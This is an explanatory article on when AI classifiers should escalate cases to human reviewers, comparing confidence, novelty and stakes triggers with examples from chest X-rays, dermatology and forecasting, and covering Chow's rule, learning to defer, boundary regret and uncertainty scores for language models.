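# Routing AI decisions to human review by novelty, confidence or stakes

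## What it means to route a case by confidence, novelty or stakes

Many organisations let an AI system decide most of their cases and ask people to check a few. Hospitals do this with scans, social media companies with posts that may break their rules, and retailers with sales forecasts. People cannot check every case, so the organisation needs a rule for choosing which ones they see. The most common rule is to route by confidence, which means sending people the cases where the AI rates its answer least likely to be right. Routing by novelty means sending them the cases least like the data the AI learned from, and routing by stakes means sending them the cases where a mistake would be most serious.

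Routing by confidence and routing by novelty can give different results for the same chest X-ray. In *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) built a classifier with three possible answers: pneumonia, COVID-19 and no findings. They then tested it on 8,500 X-rays with other abnormalities, including emphysema, scarring, nodules and pneumothorax (air in the chest that can collapse a lung). Suppose a hospital uses such a classifier and sends a radiologist every X-ray with a confidence below 90%. If the classifier labels a patient's pneumothorax "pneumonia, 97%", nobody reviews the X-ray. Xu and colleagues call such errors "silent failures".

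The 97% only compares pneumonia with the classifier's other two labels. The classifier computes one probability for each label, and these must add up to 100%, with nothing set aside for "none of these". If the X-ray shares the features that separated pneumonia from the other two labels in training, pneumonia gets a probability near 100%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a classifier for cats and dogs, which may label an airplane as one or the other with high confidence, although an airplane looks like neither.

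### The basic terms

Escalating a case means sending it to a human reviewer instead of letting the AI's decision stand. The trigger is the quantity that determines whether a case is escalated. The review budget is the number or share of cases that people have time to review. For example, *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) compared ways of choosing X-rays for review at budgets from 5% to 50% of cases.

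Confidence is the probability the AI assigns to its own answer being right. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) explain that designers usually measure it by the highest label probability and set a threshold below which the AI gives no answer. To send 10% of cases to review, designers run the model on past cases it was not trained on, sort these by confidence, and put the threshold at the tenth percentile. (Much of this literature instead reports "coverage", the share of cases the AI keeps, which here would be 90%.) The share sent to review stays near 10% only while new cases resemble the past ones. If a new disease arrives and the classifier labels it with high confidence, those cases skip review and the queue does not grow.

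Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a classifier is well calibrated, its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Good calibration across a batch of answers doesn't guarantee good calibration for a small group within it. Suppose a classifier gives 2,000 answers at 97% confidence and 1,940 of them are right, which is perfect calibration. Forty of the 60 errors could still be X-rays of diseases for which the classifier has no label, and its accuracy on those 40 would be zero despite its 97% confidence.

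Novelty is how much a case differs from the data the AI learned from. Researchers also call novel cases out-of-distribution. Designers can't measure novelty directly, so they estimate it with a novelty score and escalate the cases that score above some threshold.

Stakes are the harm a wrong decision would do in a given case. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) worked with photographs of skin conditions and rated each of the rarer conditions as low, medium or high risk, based on what could happen to an untreated patient. Two conditions can be equally unfamiliar to the classifier even if one is low risk and the other high. Stakes also affect how likely a disease must be before treatment makes sense. If a missed disease and a false alarm are equally harmful, a doctor should treat once disease is more likely than not. In one of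 the settings that Shah and colleagues examined, a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to one in six. The decision for a patient with a 20% chance of disease then changes from "don't treat" to "treat", even though the chance of disease is the same.

Confidence, novelty and stakes are all proxies for the gain from review, which is the expected reduction in harm from errors when a person reviews a case. Reviewing a low-confidence case is a poor use of time if the reviewer would do no better than the AI. Even a reviewer who knows more than the AI may not change the decision. Shah and colleagues point out that a radiologist can revise the odds of a disease without changing whether the patient is admitted or discharged.

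Some designers therefore train the system to predict when a person is likely to do better than the AI and to escalate those cases, a method called learning to defer. The older method, learning to reject, doesn't take into account who handles the case afterwards. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) sets out this difference formally. Learning to defer needs examples of how the person performs, however, and there may be hardly any for unfamiliar cases.

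### Ambiguity, novelty and rarity

A classifier can go wrong because a case is ambiguous or because it is novel. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, treats these as separate reasons to decline. An ambiguous case stays uncertain however much similar data the AI has seen. For example, two diseases may look the same on an X-ray because the image lacks the detail that would tell them apart. The survey also counts as ambiguous the cases that a model gets wrong because its form is too simple for the problem, since more data does not fix that either. A novel case is difficult because it is too unlike anything in the training data, and the right additional data would help.

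A case can be either, both or neither. For the three-label X-ray classifier:

| X-ray | Ambiguous? | Novel? |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, textbook pneumonia | No | No |
| Faint haze that could be early pneumonia or nothing | Yes | No |
| Large pneumothorax, obvious to a radiologist | No | Yes |
| Small shadow that could be a nodule or a scar | Yes | Yes |

A confidence trigger suits the faint haze, where the classifier should split its probability between two labels, but it may well miss the pneumothorax. Li and colleagues attribute this to confusing doubt about which known label applies with doubt about whether the case is of a known kind at all. A radiologist may do no better than the classifier on the haze without ordering another test, but can identify the pneumothorax at a glance. People who use a novelty trigger hope that many unfamiliar cases are like the pneumothorax. Those that resemble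 the small shadow will leave the reviewer in doubt as well.

Novelty does not imply error, either. Li and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the correct label intact, such as images from a different hospital's machine, from the arrival of a new class. The classifier may well recognize pneumonia in an image from the new machine, but it has no correct label to give for the pneumothorax. A novelty trigger can escalate both cases, though reviewing the pneumonia case may not improve the result. Hendrickx and colleagues list several reasons cases become novel: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions change over time, and some people deliberately design inputs to mislead a classifier. The patient can also be unfamiliar. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that withholds its prediction for patients younger than those in its training data.

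A condition's rarity is how often it occurs among patients, whereas its novelty depends on what the designers put in the training data. A disease that affects one person in a million may be familiar to a classifier trained on every known scan of it. Emphysema is common, but it was novel to the classifier of Xu and colleagues because they deliberately left it out of the training data.

In practice the two often occur together, since rare conditions leave few examples to learn from. In the skin photographs collected by Guha Roy and colleagues, the 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases. Hundreds of others shared the remaining 20%, so a clinic would see one of these rarer conditions in about one patient in five. The researchers considered a condition common enough to learn if their collection had at least 100 cases of it. They called the other 199 conditions "outliers", some of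 which had a single case, and made sure that none of the outlier conditions in the test had appeared in training. In a deployed system the distinction would be less clear, as the researchers acknowledge, because the system will have seen a few examples of some rare conditions, which are then neither familiar nor entirely novel.

### The broken leg

The claim under examination is that people add the most value in unusual cases but are also worst calibrated in them. (A well-calibrated doctor who is "90% sure" is right nine times in ten.) The first part is the argument for a novelty trigger. The second implies that reviewers' confidence may be least reliable in the cases this trigger sends them.

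The first part goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared the judgement of clinicians with that of simple formulas. Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion score to give a 90% probability that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist hears that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. Broken legs are so rare that none appeared in the data behind it, but general knowledge about injuries and getting around is enough to reject its prediction. Researchers now use the term broken-leg cue for a rare, decisive fact that a person can see but the statistical model does not use.

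Meehl did not think that this example settled the matter in favour of clinicians. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted its logic but replied that people see too many exceptions. They argued that when clinicians were free to override a formula, their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. An override is a person's replacement or adjustment of the AI's decision or forecast. If a clinician overrode 50 yes-or-no predictions, ten of them because of real broken legs, and the formula was right in 30 of the other 40 cases, the clinician would have corrected 20 predictions and spoiled 30, but would remember the broken legs. A broken leg is also an unusually good cue, because anyone can verify it and nobody doubts its effect on mobility. Little of what strikes a clinician as special about a patient is as easy to verify or as certain in its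 effect. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might do better than the formula, but said that nobody had tested this properly.

This old dispute applies less directly to a novelty trigger than it may seem, partly because the broken leg is not among the equation's inputs. The professor's age, field and introversion score are all ordinary, so a novelty score based only on those inputs would be low. A pneumothorax is different because what makes it unusual is in the image. Evidence that people do well with information the machine lacks therefore does not yet support sending them the cases the machine rates as novel.

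The other difference is that Meehl's clinicians chose their own exceptions, whereas with a trigger the system selects which cases the reviewer sees. This limits how many exceptions the reviewer can find, but the reviewer can still find too many among the cases in the queue.

The second part of the claim has a plausible mechanism. People learn how far to trust their own judgement from feedback, and a radiologist who sees a disease once in five years gets very little. But a poorly calibrated radiologist can still be more accurate than the classifier. The classifier is always wrong about a disease it has no label for, so a radiologist who is right 60% of the time is a large improvement, even if they claim to be 90% sure. Their overconfidence causes harm later, when the hospital skips a second opinion because the first reader sounded certain. Both parts of the claim could therefore be true, and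 the case for escalating would then depend on what the organisation does with the reviewer's answer.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Theorists can work out when a review is worthwhile by making assumptions about how accurate the person and the AI are and how harmful each error is. It takes data to show whether radiologists are that accurate on an unfamiliar disease. In benchmark tests, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar images and check whether confidence or a novelty score better identifies the unfamiliar images or the AI's errors. Usually no person takes part, so these tests don't show whether a reviewer would have improved on the AI.

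Replays of past cases also include human reviewers' decisions. Shah and colleagues took 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had already read for an earlier study. They ranked the X-rays by each trigger, using only what was known before review. The radiologist's reading informed the decision on the highest-ranked X-rays, up to the review budget, and the AI's decision stood for the rest. The same readings can be used to test any number of triggers. But the radiologists made them before there was a review queue, and people may read differently when they know that a system has flagged a case as suspicious. The study also took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer for each radiologist. An error that most radiologists share would therefore count as correct, which is a particular problem for unusual cases.

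Experiments on people can record accuracy and confidence for the same answers, so they are the most direct test of the second part of the claim. They can also vary the mix of cases in the queue and measure how decisions change. However, it is hard to keep a rare case rare in an hour-long session.

Company forecasting produces quick, undisputed outcomes, which medicine seldom does. Firms keep the algorithm's forecast, the planner's adjustment and the eventual sales. Researchers use these records to calculate forecast value added, the change in accuracy when a person adjusts an algorithm's forecast. Because planners mostly choose for themselves which forecasts to adjust, the records are more relevant to the complaint of Dawes, Faust and Meehl than to any trigger for human review.

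Screening trials can assign patients at random to different arrangements and count the cancers each one finds. These trials give the strongest evidence on whether a whole arrangement works, though they may not show how much of the effect came from the trigger. Content moderation's operating records cover far more decisions than any trial, and they are the best place to see routing by stakes, because platforms can rank posts by likely harm and by how many people will see them. However, they mostly lack an independent standard of correctness, since a platform often counts its errors by relying on its own later decision about the same post.

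## Theory: when a human review is worth its cost

Every escalation rule compares the expected loss from letting the AI's decision stand with the expected loss from sending the case to a person. The earliest rule assigns the same loss to every review. Later rules also account for the person's mistakes and the stakes of each case, which can change the set of cases worth reviewing.

### Chow's rule

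C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, studied machines that recognise printed characters. These machines could withhold an answer on doubtful characters and leave them for a second scan or for a person to inspect. Chow derived the best rule for withholding answers in 1957 and worked out its consequences in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977).

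Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a review costs t. An answer with confidence m is wrong with probability 1 − m, so accepting it without review costs 1 − m on average. The machine should therefore escalate when 1 − m is greater than t, or equivalently when its confidence is below 1 − t. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 90%. For any error rate an organisation will accept, no rule escalates fewer cases than a confidence threshold.

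Reviews have diminishing returns under this rule. With a threshold of 90%, nine out of ten reviews of cases just below it go to answers that were already right. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, the machine should not escalate any yes-or-no question, because the likelier answer has at least a 50% chance of being right.

All this assumes that the probabilities are right. Chow showed how to calculate a machine's error rate from its confidence levels alone. If a classifier labels 100 X-rays of pneumothorax "pneumonia" at 97% confidence, this calculation gives three errors, although all 100 labels are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. That would not solve the pneumothorax problem,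 because the hospital would have to set the "pneumonia" threshold above 97% to catch those X-rays. Radiologists would then also receive every genuine pneumonia with a confidence of 97% or less.

The fixed price is a second weakness, because reviewers do worse on some cases than on others. A fixed price is reasonable for printed letters, which almost anyone can read, but much less reasonable for a faint haze on an X-ray.

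### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their system has a classifier and a router, which decides whether the classifier or a person answers each case. The aim of training is to minimise the expected number of errors that the two make together:

E[(1 − r) × (1 if the AI is wrong) + r × (1 if the person is wrong)]

In this formula r is 1 if the router escalates the case and 0 if it does not, so only one of the two error terms counts for each case. The best router escalates a case when the person's answer is more likely to be right than the AI's. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add a fixed price c for each review, which gives the rule:

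Escalate if the AI's expected error > the person's expected error + c

Leaving out the person's error turns this into Chow's rule, while setting c to zero gives the basic form of learning to defer.

An error count is a poor guide for training because small changes to the classifier usually leave it unchanged. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces it with a smooth substitute and adds "defer" to the classifier's list of labels. Each training case includes the correct label and an expert's answer. Training always raises the probability of the correct label, and it also raises the probability of "defer" if the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this produces the same router as minimising the errors directly.

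*Predict Responsibly* compared learning to defer with learning to reject. Systems that learned to defer were more accurate when both kinds escalated the same share of cases. Training the classifier and router together also lets the classifier specialise. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the classifier can concentrate on doing easy tasks well if a person can handle the harder ones.

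Verma and Nalisnick also found that Mozannar and Sontag's method can give very poor estimates of how often the person is right. They tested it on small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the others. For 39.4% of the test images, the estimated chance that the expert was right exceeded 100%. Even when capped at 100%, the estimates differed from the expert's actual accuracy by an average of 7.58 percentage points. Their own method, which treats each label and the expert as separate yes-or-no questions, reduced the average gap to 3.01 points. A router with poor estimates may still make the right choice for a single case, because it only has to identify who is more likely to be right. To pick the 100 cases out of 1,000 where review would help most, it also has to estimate how much better the person would do on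 each.

### Stakes and boundary regret

Shah and colleagues start from the value of information, which is how much a decision-maker expects to gain from hearing a person's opinion before acting. An error rate, by contrast, counts a missed cancer and a needless follow-up scan equally.

Their calculation begins with the AI's belief, meaning its probability for each possible state of the patient. Each available action, such as treating or not treating, has an expected payoff under that belief, and the AI chooses the action with the highest. A radiologist's reading then changes the belief. The boundary regret is what the organisation would lose, under the new belief, by sticking with the AI's action:

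Boundary regret = payoff of the best action − payoff of the AI's action (both under the new belief)

If the AI's action is still the best one, the boundary regret is zero. Nobody knows the reading before the review, so a case's score is the average boundary regret over the radiologist's possible readings, weighted by their probability.

The average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the radiologist. Let V(b) be the payoff of the best action under a belief b. If b₀ is the belief before the reading and b₁ the belief after it, the value of consulting is the average of V(b₁) minus V(b₀). Suppose the hospital keeps the AI's action whatever the radiologist reports. Readings that raise the probability of disease balance those that lower it, so b₁ equals b₀ on average. The payoff of a fixed action is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so its average after the reading equals its payoff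 before, which was V(b₀) because the AI's action was the best one under b₀. The value of consulting is therefore the average of V(b₁) minus the payoff of the AI's action under b₁, which is the average boundary regret.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease, and that missing the disease causes a loss of 5 while treating unnecessarily causes a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.5 without treatment and 0.9 with it, so the AI chooses not to treat. A radiologist who reviews the patient's X-ray has a one in five chance of reporting disease, which would raise the probability of disease to 40%. Otherwise the probability falls to 2.5%. After a report of disease, the expected loss would be 2 without treatment and 0.6 with it, so the boundary regret is 1.4. After the other reading, it is zero. The review is therefore worth a fifth of 1.4, or 0.28.

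If the loss from a missed disease is only 1, the threshold for treatment rises from about 17% to 50%. The radiologist's report still raises the probability of disease to 40%, but the hospital would not treat the patient with or without the report, so the review has no value. Shah and colleagues reproduced this effect in simulations with 10,000 cases each. In one set, no review had any value because the same safe action was always best, even though the person's opinion improved the predictions more than it did in a comparison set where many reviews were worthwhile.

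The equality holds for ideal beliefs, but real systems have to use estimates. In one simulation with two possible states, the researchers distorted the AI's belief by multiplying or dividing the odds by about 2.7. Their method then assigned a positive value to about half of the worthless reviews.

Novel cases cause a more basic problem, because the calculation covers only the states and actions that designers have listed. A classifier whose three labels don't include pneumothorax gives it zero probability, and updating on a radiologist's reading cannot raise that. The estimated value of a review could then be zero for the X-ray on which a radiologist would help most. Designers could add a state called "something else", but they would have to choose its probability and decide how bad each action would be in that state.

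Boundary regret is also never negative, because the theory assumes that the organisation makes the best possible use of the reviewer's opinion, which includes ignoring a bad one. But in many organisations the reviewer's decision replaces the AI's, so a review can do harm.

### A worked example

When the reviewer's decision replaces the AI's, the gain from each review is:

Gain = cost of an error × (AI's error rate − reviewer's error rate)

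The following invented organisation has 1,000 cases and enough staff for 100 reviews.

| Kind of case | Number | AI's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Cost of an error | Gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 1% | 2% | 1 | −0.01 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 40% | 38% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Novel | 60 | 30% | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
| High-stakes | 40 | 5% | 3% | 20 | 0.40 |

The AI is least confident on the ambiguous cases, so a confidence trigger uses all 100 reviews on them and gains 2. A novelty trigger sends the 60 novel cases to reviewers and gains 9, leaving 40 reviews unused. A stakes trigger sends the 40 high-stakes cases and gains 16, leaving 60 unused. Ranking the cases by gain fills the budget with the high-stakes and novel cases and gains 25. Without any review, the AI's errors would cause a loss of 106, so even the best choice of cases removes less than a quarter of the total.

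The confidence trigger gains the least even though it sends the most AI errors to review. The AI makes 68 errors on average, including 40 in the ambiguous cases, 18 in the novel cases and two in the high-stakes cases. But reviewers make 38 errors on the same ambiguous cases. Better calibration would not help, because even if the AI's confidence exactly matched its accuracy, at 60% for the ambiguous cases and 70% for the novel ones, the trigger would still select the ambiguous cases.

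The limited budget has the same effect as a price on each review. At a price of 0.05, reviewing an ambiguous case would not be worthwhile even if reviewers had nothing else to do. Any price between 0.02 and 0.15 would select the same 100 cases for review as ranking by gain.

The results are sensitive to the reviewers' error rates. If reviewers get 35% of the novel cases wrong instead of 15%, the novelty trigger loses 3. Ranking by gain would then replace the novel cases with 60 ambiguous ones, for a total gain of 17.2. But an organisation that still assumed a 15% error rate would keep sending the novel cases and gain only 13. The stakes trigger's gain of 16 also depends on a difference of just two percentage points. If reviewers got 6% of the high-stakes cases wrong instead of 3%, the trigger would lose 8. The example also treats these error rates as fixed, although reviewers' accuracy may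 change with the mix of cases in their queue.

### The reviewer's accuracy and calibration

If the reviewer's decision always replaces the AI's, the gain from review depends only on how accurate each of them is and how much an error costs. The reviewer's confidence does not enter the formula. The calibration of that confidence becomes important when reviewers can choose whether to override the AI, ask for a second opinion or stop.

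In the version of the example where reviewers get 35% of the 60 novel cases wrong, they might recognise what they are looking at in 20 cases and make one error, but have to guess in the other 40 and make 20 errors. If the AI's error rate is 30% in both groups, it would make 18 errors on its own. Reviewers who replace its decision in all 60 cases make 21 errors, three more than the AI. If they override it only in the 20 cases they recognise, there are 13 errors, one by the reviewers and 12 by the AI. Knowing when to rely on their own judgement therefore lets reviewers reduce the AI's errors by five, even though they are no better at judging the cases.

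Reviewers need to know how accurate they are in the cases they don't recognise, not just feel more confident in the ones they do. Suppose they feel 99% sure in those 20 cases and 80% sure in the other 40, where their accuracy is only 50%. They can tell the groups apart, but they would still override the AI in both, because 80% is higher than the AI's 70% accuracy.

Chow's rule also applies to a first reviewer deciding whether to seek a second opinion. If a second opinion costs a fifth as much as an error and is always right, the reviewer should ask for one whenever their own chance of being wrong is above 20%. The overconfident radiologist described earlier, who feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time, would not ask. The expected cost of that decision is 40% of the cost of an error, twice the cost of the second opinion. An organisation that expects overconfidence on novel cases could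 require a second reading of all of them, however sure the first reader is.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Following whichever of the AI and the reviewer is more confident can be less accurate than following either one alone, even if both are well calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the probabilities from two or more calibrated predictors into a yes-or-no decision. Unless the rule practically always follows the same predictor, it does worse than the least accurate one on some set of cases. Averaging the probabilities or taking a majority vote is therefore not guaranteed to match even the least accurate predictor. Neither is a confidence trigger on yes-or-no questions, which follows the AI above the threshold and the reviewer below it.

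The proof contains a recipe for building such sets of cases. In this small example, an AI and a doctor each estimate the probability of disease in 34 patients:

| Patients | Actual condition | AI's estimate | Doctor's estimate | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Healthy | 80% | 40% | Ill (wrong) |
| 4 | Ill | 100% | 40% | Ill (right) |
| 24 | Ill | 80% | 100% | Ill (right) |

Suppose an AI and a doctor, both perfectly calibrated, assess the same 34 patients. The AI estimates an 80% chance of disease for 30 of them, of whom 24 are ill. The doctor estimates a 40% chance for ten, of whom four are ill. The same six healthy patients are in both groups. The AI is 80% sure that they are ill and the doctor is only 60% sure that they are not, so following the more confident one leads to six errors. The AI alone makes the same six errors, and the doctor alone makes four. If another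 34 patients are added with the estimates swapped, the AI and the doctor each make ten errors in total, while following the more confident one leads to 12.

The AI's 80% estimate is accurate across all 30 patients, but the doctor disagrees with it about six of them, and none of those six is ill. Calibration describes how each predictor does separately, so choosing between them requires knowing how often each is right when they disagree.

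As an exception to the theorem, it is safe to follow a calibrated predictor when it gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Peng and colleagues suggest that either the person or the AI could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Meehl's broken leg would justify such an override. The guarantee does not hold at 95% certainty, or for a reviewer who is often "certain" and wrong.

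The theorem does not show how often these failures happen in practice. It concerns accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for more than two labels or for other measures of loss. They also identify two ways around it. Combining predictions can work reliably if the predictors make their mistakes independently, but an organisation cannot generally ensure this for a person and an AI. The other way is to learn from records of how the person and the AI did on the same cases, as learning to defer does. The theorem does not apply directly to novelty and stakes triggers, because they use information other than the two probabilities. An organisation that uses these triggers still needs evidence that reviewers do better than the AI on the selected cases.

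### Estimating human error without records

For novel cases, designers have few or no records of how reviewers perform, so they have to estimate the reviewers' error rate. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the damage from a wrong estimate is, per case, at most twice the estimate's average error. But an average can hide a large mistake about a small group. In the worked example, an organisation believes reviewers get 15% of novel cases wrong when they really get 35% wrong. Its estimate is off by 20 percentage points for those cases, but by only 1.2 points on average across all 1,000 cases.

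If all errors are equally harmful and reviews are free, escalating a case is worthwhile whenever the reviewer's error rate is lower than the AI's, so designers may not need to know either rate precisely. A hospital can safely assume that the reviewer is more accurate on a disease the classifier has no label for. It needs much better evidence to assume the same for ordinary pneumonia in images from an unfamiliar machine, if the AI still gets 95% of those right.

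Even plentiful records may not be enough to route cases well when the person knows something that the system does not. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a router makes the best choices only if it can distinguish the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is. Their example is a doctor who has cared for a patient for years. The router can estimate how well the doctor does on average for patients with similar scans, but it cannot identify the particular patient whose history makes the doctor the better choice. Improving the router does not remove this problem because, as Nalisnick and colleagues note, a router detailed enough to predict everything the person would contribute might make the person unnecessary.

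An organisation can collect records as it goes, but its own trigger for review will bias them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, warn that the cases selected for review can differ statistically from future ones. Their system reweights past human answers to allow for this, and uses each new answer to correct the AI on similar cases. It also requests some reviews mainly to improve the AI, a benefit that the gain formula leaves out. In tests on language, vision, driving and robotics data, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with.

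Zhang and colleagues assume that the human answer is always correct. This makes sense if the goal is to match human preferences, and it is also why their system escalates ambiguous cases, where a person's answer settles the matter. But a radiologist's opinion about a faint haze does not settle whether the patient has pneumonia. If reviewers can be wrong, the organisation has to check a sample of their answers against an independent standard, such as later test results, and this takes a long time for rare kinds of case. In ten novel cases, a reviewer with a 15% error rate would make one or two mistakes on average and one with a 35% error rate three or four, so chance could easily hide the difference between a useful review and a harmful one.

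## Benchmark tests: how confidence and novelty are measured and which finds the errors

Records of reviewers' mistakes are scarce, so most benchmark tests leave out the reviewer and check only whether a score ranks the AI's errors first for review. On familiar kinds of image, plain confidence usually works better than novelty scores. Novelty scores do better mainly when the images belong to classes missing from the training data.

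### Scores from the classifier's output

A classifier first gives each label a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 100%:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray logits of 4 for pneumonia, 1 for COVID-19 and 0 for no findings. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the classifier's confidence in pneumonia is 54.6/58.3, or 94%.

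Entropy takes the other labels into account as well:

Entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels share it equally. An X-ray with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% has an entropy of 0.67, while one with 60%, 20% and 20% has an entropy of 0.95, though the confidence is 60% in both. With only two labels, entropy and confidence always rank cases in the same order.

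An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate full ensembles as the best source of uncertainty estimates, though also among the most expensive. Designers average the networks' probabilities and can also measure how much the networks disagree:

Disagreement = entropy of the average − average of the entropies

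Suppose four networks choose between pneumonia and one other label, and each gives pneumonia a 50% chance. The average is 50%, and the disagreement is zero because all four give the same probability. If two networks instead give 95% and two give 5%, the average is still 50% but the disagreement is 0.49. In theory, the first pattern indicates an ambiguous case and the second a gap in the training data. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off.

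A conformal prediction set lists the labels that remain plausible for a case. To build one, designers need n labeled past cases that were not used in training. For each case, they subtract the probability the model gave the correct label from 1, then sort the results from smallest to largest. If they want the set to include the correct label at least 90% of the time, they pick the value at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 past cases, this is the 90th value. If that value is 0.7, the set for a new case contains every label with a probability of at least 30%.

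An X-ray scored 55% for pneumonia and 40% for no findings gets a prediction set containing both labels, and the hospital could escalate every X-ray whose set does not contain exactly one label. But the 90% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones. The pneumothorax labelled "pneumonia, 97%" gets a set containing only the wrong label, so this rule would not escalate it.

### Distance from the training data

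Many novelty scores use the classifier's features, the list of numbers that its last internal layer computes from an image before the logits. To compute the Mahalanobis distance, designers take the average features μ of each class in the training data and measure how far the new case's features h are from the nearest average:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A difference of 5 adds 25 to D² for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 10.

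Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to the closest training example, or to the tenth or fiftieth closest. They suit classes that take several distinct forms, because the average of such a class may lie in a gap with no real cases. Other methods don't use the classifier's features. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe some that estimate how probable an input is under a model of the training data, and others that compress an input, try to rebuild it and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty.

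A novelty score based on distances between features can miss a new disease. The network learned its features to separate the known labels, so it may have discarded whatever distinguishes the new disease from them. A pneumothorax could then be right next to the pneumonia cases and get a low novelty score as well as a high confidence.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, eventually become more confident as a case moves away from the training data. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These units divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying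 an input by ever larger numbers eventually takes it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the top logit and the others almost always keeps growing, so the softmax probability of the top class approaches 100%.

A small example is a classifier with one input x and training values between −5 and 5. Its logits are 0.4x for label A and 0.1x for label B, so its confidence in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3x)).

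| x | Where it lies | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Among the training data | 65% |
| 5 | At the edge | 82% |
| 10 | Outside | 95% |
| 20 | Far outside | 99.8% |

No training case supports the last two figures. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the logits by a constant, but this only moves the problem to larger values of x. With the logits halved, confidence still reaches 95% at x = 20.

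Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so they also measured confidence on real images. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The network's average confidence was 95% on new photographs of those classes and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Confidence therefore carries some information about novelty, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar photographs would also accept 78% of the house numbers.

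Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence on images of random noise. This reduced its average confidence on house numbers to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes, confidence stayed at 76%. The training helped with images that look nothing like the original data but not with unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs, which are closer to the problem of a new disease on an otherwise normal X-ray.

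### Scores for language models

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score lower. For example, 20 tokens at 95% each give only 36%. Designers can correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 95%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that probability can also be a poor guide to correctness when the same answer has many valid phrasings, since these share the probability between them.

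Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model how sure it is. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), changing the prompt does not reliably remove overconfidence from these statements, although combining them with repeated sampling can help.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times and measuring how far the answers agree. To compute semantic entropy, designers group answers that mean the same thing, using a model to check whether each answer implies the other. They then apply the entropy formula to the groups. If seven answers out of ten agree and the other three share a different meaning, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten answers mean the same thing, it is zero, even if each is worded differently.

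*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) tested four methods on 685,000 long answers to science questions from up to 20 models. Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated, while stated confidence and scores built from token probabilities were badly calibrated. The paper links the failure of token probabilities to instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests and tends to push these probabilities towards the extremes.

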